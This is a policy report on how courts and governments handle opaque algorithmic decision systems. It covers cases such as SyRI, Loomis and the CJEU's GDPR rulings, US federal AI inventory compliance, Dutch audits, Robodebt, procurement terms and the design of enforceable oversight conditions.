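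A Dutch case concerned SyRI, a system that linked government files to find possible benefit and tax fraud. It could draw on 17 categories of data, and a "risk report" on someone could stay in a register for two years without that person's knowledge. The State said the model gave points for each risk indicator and selected cases that reached a cut-off. It called the model a simple decision tree but kept the indicators secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour. SyRI may therefore have been much like the benefits office's scorecard, but people outside government could not read it.

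The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud was a compelling aim, but ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The court could not check the State's description of the model and found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. It also could not tell whether the model discriminated, which was a concern because the State had used SyRI only in "problem" districts. Officials checked the results for errors before issuing reports, but the court considered this insufficient, partly because the final selection was secret too.

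The Hague District Court based its ruling on several faults together, including the lack of an independent review before each project, so the ruling does not ban opaque systems in general. The court left open whether further legal safeguards could have compensated for the lack of insight into the model, and it did not order the State to disclose the model. It also did not have to decide whether publishing a neural network that nobody could follow would be enough. Its reasoning suggests that it would not, since millions of weights would not help anyone defend herself either.

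The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) came closest to ruling on machine learning itself in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The case concerned an EU directive under which airlines pass booking data to national units, which compare it with databases and "pre-determined" criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court held that "pre-determined" rules out machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program picked someone out, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy.

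The CJEU also held that, during the administrative procedure, a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court, although she need not see the criteria themselves. If she goes to court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. She must be able to examine them too, unless State security is at stake.

The ban rests on one word in one directive, so it does not automatically extend to benefits or health care. The argument about remedies could apply much more widely, because a network is no easier to understand once it stops learning.

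### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a different result in State v. Loomis (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when denying him probation and sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because COMPAS's developer treated its method as a trade secret.

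The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS. It reasoned that Loomis could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers. It also held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports to judges must carry warnings that the method is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as higher risks than it should.

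These warnings give a judge reason to doubt every score but do not help her decide how much to discount a particular one. Loomis could correct a wrong date of birth, but he could not argue that the tool gave too much weight to his age.

Differences in the facts explain some of the contrast between Loomis and SyRI. Both models were secret and may have been quite simple, but Loomis knew his score and could see the inputs, whereas people flagged by SyRI might not know that a report existed. Still, the Wisconsin court thought that checking the inputs was enough, while the Hague court wanted the model itself to be verifiable.

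### What EU law requires now

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most cases where the regulation permits such decisions, she can also demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result.

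In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the National Law Review explains. The court rejected the argument by SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to lenders. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German judges' account that a low score nearly always led to a refusal. A benefits office whose caseworkers approve almost every refusal that a model recommends might be in the same position, although SCHUFA and the lenders were separate organisations.

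The fullest account of what an explanation must contain comes from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator turned down an Austrian woman, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she should get the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year of scores calculated under the same rule, so that she could check the company's answer.

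In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the affected person had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company cannot refuse to explain a system because it is complex. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

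In October 2026 Germany's top civil court applied this to SCHUFA, rejecting the bureau's blanket trade-secret defence and holding that it must explain how it weighs each type of data, according to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. A court in Dresden must now rehear four cases and decide how much SCHUFA has to disclose.

The GDPR leaves a gap where a human really does make the decision with a model's help. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* partly fills it by letting the affected person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe it harms her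 health, safety or fundamental rights.

A claimant refused benefits would probably have this right. A screening patient probably would not, because the hospital's system is high-risk under the medical device rules, not Annex III. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Covington, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). But it covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed the main rules for them, so it is unclear whether a claimant can use it yet.

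Article 86 may also give her less than she expects. An office could tell her that a model rated her claim as high-risk, and that a caseworker refused it after considering the rating and a gap in her records. That would describe the model's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the model rated her claim as high-risk.

### Whether a post-hoc tool could supply the explanation

Many post-hoc tools do not clearly meet the requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied". LIME describes a simpler stand-in for the model, and a Shapley value depends on how the tool treats missing facts.

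The German ruling suits scorecards much better than neural networks. In the earlier two-fact example, an income mismatch added 20 points to a claimant's score if the bank account was old and 36 if it was new, so the network has no single weight for the mismatch that the office could report.

Counterfactual explanations are the most promising kind of reason to give. The CJEU considers that a court could find it sufficient to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. The public body can check such a statement by rerunning the model with the changed data, but it would still have to show that it had not chosen the counterfactual to hide discrimination.

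Even a faithful explanation does not show that the decision was right. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany have made this point mathematically about the most popular explanation tools, and that a Polish legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". The criticism is fair if an office sends a claimant only a technical explanation. But if she learns that she would have been paid if she had kept her old bank account, she can at least argue that the law does not allow the office to hold the new account against her.

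A good refusal letter would state the legal test and the facts on which the office thinks the applicant fails it, list the data the model used, and give the smallest realistic changes that would have altered the model's output. If the office cannot match the model's result to any legal test, it should not send the letter.

### The British rules and the duty to inquire

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists these as the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. The benefits office could therefore avoid Article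 22C by having a caseworker review each refusal properly.

Huq argues that an older rule could help in such cases. It requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock stated the rule in a 1976 House of Lords case about grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep the schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. The Secretary of State thought there was too little time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to go ahead with an earlier plan to replace the schools. But he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

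Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation must ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, and must also look into the facts of the case. How much she must ask depends on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the system. If the supplier tells the benefits office that its model is 95% accurate, the office might have to find out whether that figure came from claims like the ones it handles.

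This argument's weakness is that courts apply the duty leniently. They leave it mainly to the authority to decide what to ask, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the answers. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because information about a system's reliability can become so central that deciding without it would be irrational. Huq's view is plausible for an office that never tested its model, but a court would probably not intervene if the office had commissioned one mediocre test.

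The duty to inquire does not entitle the claimant to reasons either. She could use it to challenge the office's preparation, but only if she knew that a model was involved, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often do not know this.

### A fresh decision instead of an explanation

Some offices may prefer to offer a new decision by a caseworker who considers the whole claim without the model. She can then give her own reasons, so nobody needs to explain the model. This could work well for benefit refusals, because a caseworker can apply the eligibility rules to the file herself. She must not see the model's score or the first result, since people tend to follow a machine's output.

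Human review works best before the office refuses anyone. The CJEU reasoned that people cannot make full use of their right to contest an automated decision unless they first understand the reasons for it. An office that refuses automatically and offers a human decision only on appeal would therefore still owe an explanation under the GDPR. If a caseworker makes a fresh decision before the refusal goes out, both the decision and the reasons for it are the caseworker's own.

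The caseworker time needed depends on how many people get a fresh decision. Suppose each decision takes 90 minutes, a caseworker works 1,650 hours a year, fresh decisions correct 80% of the wrongful refusals that reach them, and wrongly refused claimants are as likely to ask for one as anyone else.

| Who gets a fresh decision | Caseworkers needed | Wrongful refusals left, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
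| The 30% of refused claimants who ask | 5 or 6 | 2,280 |
| The 60% who ask | 11 | 1,560 |
| Everyone whom the model would refuse | 18 | 600 |

In the earlier comparison, the interpretable model left 1,600 people wrongly refused after appeals. The opaque model with fresh decisions does better only if at least about 58% of refused claimants ask for one. Fewer may ask if their letters give them no reason to think the office made a mistake. Having caseworkers review every refusal automatically avoids this problem and still takes far fewer people than the 91 needed to decide all 100,000 claims by hand. But if caseworkers wrongly approved 5% of the 17,000 claims that the model was right to refuse, the office would pay 850 people who did not qualify.

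A fresh decision is a poor substitute for reasons when being selected is itself the harm. A claimant flagged by the model for a fraud check may have gone through the check before anyone reconsiders. Even if a caseworker reviews the flag first, the law may set no criteria for whom to check, so she has little to base a fresh decision on.

Having a person redo the assessment without the AI system, so that they can explain the result, can also lose the benefit of a more accurate system. If a screening network finds cancers from signs that radiologists cannot see, a radiologist who rereads the scan without it will miss them. The patient then gets a reason she can understand, but the result is more likely to be wrong.

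Fresh decisions also don't show the office what is wrong with the model. If the model wrongly refuses one group far more often than others, caseworkers will correct the cases one at a time while the model keeps making the same error. The office should record which refusals caseworkers overturn and compare the rates between groups.

### What a court could settle

Judges could decide whether the CJEU's objection to self-learning systems also applies to a frozen neural network, which does not change after training. If the objection is only to systems that can change their own criteria, most public bodies can comply by approving each version. If the objection is that nobody can understand why the system produced a match, freezing the model does not help, and many uses of neural networks in policing and border control would be open to challenge.

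A court could also decide whether the SCHUFA ruling applies inside a single public body. If a score that caseworkers nearly always follow counts as the decision, an office could no longer avoid the GDPR's rules by having a caseworker sign off on the score. The office would then have a reason to measure how often caseworkers disagree with the model.

A court in Sofia has already asked the EU Court of Justice what Article 86 means. In a dispute over mobile phone bills, it asked whether the article lets judges demand a company's source code and whether a person is entitled to review by a human judge, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). The same court later asked whether an expert who uses AI satisfies the right to an explanation by checking the output against his own professional knowledge. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which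 lists that case as pending, warns that demanding a full account of the algorithm would make proprietary software effectively unusable in court, while demanding less could let the supplier's licence determine how much anyone can explain. A possible compromise would be to send the details only to the judge, as with trade secrets under the GDPR, but this would leave the person in much the same position as the immigrants in Hungary.

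In Britain, the most useful court case would involve a public body that relied on a supplier's accuracy figure without testing the system on its own claimants. If the judges accepted Huq's argument, the body could lose even if a caseworker had reviewed every decision and Article 22C did not apply.

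## Whether public bodies enforce the conditions they set

A court can enforce a claimant's right to reasons only if someone brings a case. Most other conditions on opaque systems, such as testing, monitoring and human review, depend on public bodies checking themselves. The United States has published the most evidence on whether they do, because its agencies must list the AI systems they use and report what they have done about the riskiest ones.

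### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Under M-25-21, federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using the systems. An earlier deadline had changed little. The Biden administration had told agencies to adopt similar safeguards by 1 December 2024 or switch their systems off. By the middle of that month, agencies had reported 227 systems that affected people's rights or safety, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. The White House budget office, OMB, had granted extensions of up to a year for 206 of them. One factor in its decisions was whether switching a system off would interrupt a critical service.

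FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done for the 2026 deadline and checked some of the answers against the agencies' own inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact system, which removes personal information from records |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported full compliance; filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems and withdrew four others from use |
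| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one of three high-impact systems; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for the one still in use |
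| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact systems, which were Microsoft Copilot tools |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Had not published an updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs is the best evidence that a deadline can work, because it uses far more high-impact systems than any other agency and took some out of service. The missing updates from Justice and Homeland Security are more worrying. The two departments account for 169 of the government's 445 high-impact systems, including an app that officers use to photograph people and search a database for their identity. They may have done the work without publishing it, but FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported before the deadline that the FBI had not completed its impact assessments.

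Agencies have hardly used waivers, the official way to skip a requirement. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* examined 20 agency compliance plans from 2025. Most described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had granted one. In April 2026 FedScoop found that the Energy Department was using a waiver to excuse a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, although the department did not classify the tool as high-impact.

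OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* required agencies to publish a summary of every active waiver by 3 April. If they withheld a system from the public list, they still had to publish how many requirements they had waived for it. Agencies' inventories suggest that many had not met the requirements, so a low number of waivers would not necessarily be good news.

### What the inventories show about testing and training

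*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tabulation of OMB's combined file for 2025, counts the answers for all 445 high-impact systems.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Training for operators | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
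| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The last column overstates the neglect, because OMB requires these answers only for systems in full use, and many of the 445 systems are still pilots or in development. Agencies answered the question about testing for 127 systems and had finished testing 45 of them, or 35%. The figures for training are the same.

The combined file also seems to leave out some of the updates agencies made in April. Labor's one high-impact system is missing, for example, so the new entries from Veterans Affairs may be missing too. Agencies were probably doing better after the deadline than the table suggests.

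Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) avoids the first problem by counting only deployed systems. It found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact systems lacked some required information about safeguards. Brookings published the report less than two weeks after the deadline, so this figure may also miss late updates.

Even a complete entry would prove little about safety, because agencies fill in OMB's form themselves and the form covers whether they have tested a system but not what error rate they found. A system that did badly could therefore get the same answer as one that did well.

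An agency can supply all the required information about its AI systems and still disclose little about how well they work. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the entries contain little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO reviewed the January version of the inventory, so its finding does not show whether the department met the April deadline.

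Agencies have kept poor records for years, under more than one administration. GAO examined 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

### Audits and registers in other countries

The Netherlands has gone further by having its national auditor examine individual systems. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms against requirements for governance, models and data, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements.

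The failures varied. Police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where crime would occur. The national identity office and the migration directorate had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office also could not independently verify whether its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. Nine systems are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government, but the auditors found problems that an agency might not have reported or even noticed.

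In a wider survey in 2024, 70 government organisations told the Dutch Court of Audit about 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half, and only about 5% were in the public algorithm register. Amsterdam's Smart Check was unusual in having an entry.

Britain relies mainly on publication. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, including its purpose, data, risks and human oversight. The government made this compulsory for central departments in 2024 through policy, not law. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records were public in January 2025. Without a list of the tools departments use, nobody outside government can tell whether a missing record means a department has no such tool or has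 not complied.

Australia is considering legislation after a scandal over an automated system that was simple enough to explain in a sentence. The Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income to estimate what they had earned each fortnight, then used the results to claim that hundreds of thousands of them owed money. The method was unlawful, and in 2023 a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor and audit them.

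On 20 July 2026 the Australian government asked its Attorney-General to develop such a framework, according to the Russian news report *Australia begins regulating 'digital officials'* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The government had not yet decided which systems to cover, whether to include contractors, what explanations people would get, how appeals would work or who would enforce the rules. Those decisions will determine whether the framework could stop another Robodebt. A duty to explain the formula would not have been enough to stop the original scheme, since someone also needed the power to halt it.

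### When the supplier controls access

A public body cannot enforce a testing condition if its contract does not let it test. To measure a system's error rate, the body needs permission to submit its own cases and record the results. To investigate a complaint, it needs to know which version of the system handled the claim and what information that version received.

Regulated financial firms have stronger reasons than most public bodies to oversee the AI systems they buy, but a survey suggests that many do not do this well. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves. According to Ifeng Finance's *Three concerns about AI trading* (2026), a Chinese news report, 81% of firms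 relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, although suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important.

The exact percentages are uncertain because only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they reported on themselves. The FCA reached a similar conclusion from separate work with around 140 firms in 2025. According to MLex (2026), it called checking supplier-led AI against a firm's own risk framework a "challenge". A small council with no data scientists would probably find this harder.

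GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases at four American agencies and shows how access problems begin. In one, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a system that helps communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long, but then could not require the supplier to test the system after the purchase. In another, FEMA could not share a damage-assessment system's outputs with state governments because it had not obtained the necessary data rights.

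Agencies can also acquire AI without asking for it. The General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot. An agency is unlikely to have written a test or performance standard for a feature it did not ask for. GAO's 13 cases were not a representative sample, but officials at all five agencies it interviewed reported trouble with contract terms, testing and access to technical experts.

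OMB now tells agencies to test AI before awarding a contract and to monitor it afterwards. For independent tests, they should use data that resemble real use and that the supplier cannot see. This matters because a supplier that has the test cases can tune its model to them. To put such advice into practice, a public body needs a contract that gives it:

- permission to test the version it will use, before purchase and at any time afterwards, with its own cases;
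- logs of each input, output, model version and human override, kept for at least as long as people can appeal;
- advance notice of every update, with the old version available until the body has tested the new one;
- prompt reports of serious faults that other customers discover;
- permission to show test results and technical records to auditors, regulators and courts;
- the right to suspend the system immediately without a penalty, and to take its data to another supplier.

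A public body that ignores the term about updates may have to do much more testing. The pensions office described earlier needs about 30,000 test cases for each version of its system. It would need about 360,000 test runs a year if the supplier changed the model every month, but about 60,000 if it could stay on each version for six months. Suppliers may charge more to keep old versions running, and the office should include that cost when it compares an opaque system with a simpler one.

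Small public bodies may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. They could buy together, or use a standard contract that central government has already negotiated. GAO found that none of the four agencies it studied was systematically recording lessons from its AI purchases, so officials may keep repeating each other's mistakes. All four agencies agreed to start recording these lessons.

### What makes a condition enforceable

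Someone outside the project should be able to tell whether a public body has broken a condition, and what must happen if it has. This requires a numerical standard, a named person responsible, a deadline, a published result and a trigger for withdrawing the system. M-25-21 sets a deadline, makes an official responsible, and requires agencies to publish some information and stop using systems that do not comply. But it does not set a maximum error rate, and agencies decide for themselves whether their tests are good enough.

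If a hospital promised that "radiologists will exercise appropriate oversight of the screening system", nobody could prove that it had broken the promise. The hospital could replace it with a condition based on a seeded error test.

| Part | Enforceable version |
|---|---|
| **Number** | Radiologists must catch at least 70 of 100 known cancers that the test software has marked as clear and mixed into their ordinary work |
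| **Owner** | The medical director, who did not choose the system, is responsible for the test |
| **Date** | The hospital completes the first test by 31 March 2027, then repeats it every six months and after each major update |
| **Published result** | The hospital publishes the number caught within 30 days, even if it is embarrassing |
| **Trigger** | If the result is below 70 or late, two radiologists read every image without the system from the next working day until the team passes a new test |

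It is important to treat a late result as a failure, as the hospital's condition does, so that reporting nothing has the same consequence as failing. In the United States, by contrast, an agency that published nothing in April could keep using its systems, while one that admitted a gap drew criticism.

The pass mark has to allow for chance. A team that catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail this test less than 1% of the time, and one that catches 60% would pass about once in 40 attempts.

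The hospital also has to be able to stop using the system if its conditions are not met. In 2024 OMB considered service interruptions when it decided whether to extend the deadline. This was reasonable, but it gave agencies that depended heavily on a system a better case for keeping it. A hospital that has let its second readers go will face similar pressure to keep its system. Before accepting the system, the hospital should show that it could return to double reading by doing it for a week.

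Whether a refusal letter gives a claimant adequate reasons is a matter of judgement, but the office can still make this condition testable. Every three months, it could ask an outside welfare adviser to read 50 randomly chosen letters and decide whether each one states the legal test and the facts on which the claimant failed it. If more than five fall short, the office might have to rewrite its letters and reopen the affected cases.

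Measuring performance can also distort behaviour. Radiologists might learn to recognise the planted images, or managers might choose easy ones. An independent tester should therefore select the images, and the hospital should compare the results with the cancers that radiologists miss in practice.

### Whether heavy conditions backfire

Critics of demanding rules argue that officials will avoid them by reclassifying their systems. Some evidence supports this. Among the systems that Brookings could match between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 32 lost their high-risk label and only eight gained one. The 32 included tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of these removals by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

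Agencies decided that a further 110 systems were not high-impact, although the rules presume that systems of those types are, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Health and Human Services lists only two of its 447 systems as high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact either, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

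Not all of these downgrades are evasion. The Energy Department's reclassified Copilot tools are general office software, and it is hard to see why they were ever classified as high-impact. A change in the rules may also explain some downgrades. Brookings describes the old test as covering systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which sounds broader than the new one. However, Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that the old definition of systems affecting people's rights used the phrase "principal basis", as the new test does.

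Agencies still have more incentive to reclassify a system than to waive requirements openly. A waiver lifts only particular requirements, and the agency has to justify and renew it, whereas deciding that a system is not high-impact removes all the requirements. This could explain why waivers are so rare.

Heavy conditions could also push staff towards using AI informally. By 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest American agencies had given an AI chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to an OMB official quoted by FedScoop. Agencies may report common uses, such as summarising a long report, in a single collective entry in their AI inventories. If a caseworker asked a chatbot to summarise a claimant's file and relied on the summary, the inventory might not show that AI had influenced the decision. Banning a tested fraud model would not help claimants much if caseworkers used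 an untested chatbot instead.

Cost is also a constraint. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that in October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. If an agency cannot afford the reviewers a system needs, that is a reason to narrow the system's use or refuse it, but also a reason not to demand human review where a cheaper check would catch the same errors.

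Regulators can make conditions harder to avoid without relaxing all of them. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision-making process than whether it is the principal basis for a decision. A test of whether AI is involved at all would cover many more systems, so the first requirements would have to be easy to meet, such as a public entry and a named owner. Regulators could then add requirements according to the harm an error could do, and have someone outside the programme approve any decision to remove a system's high-impact label.
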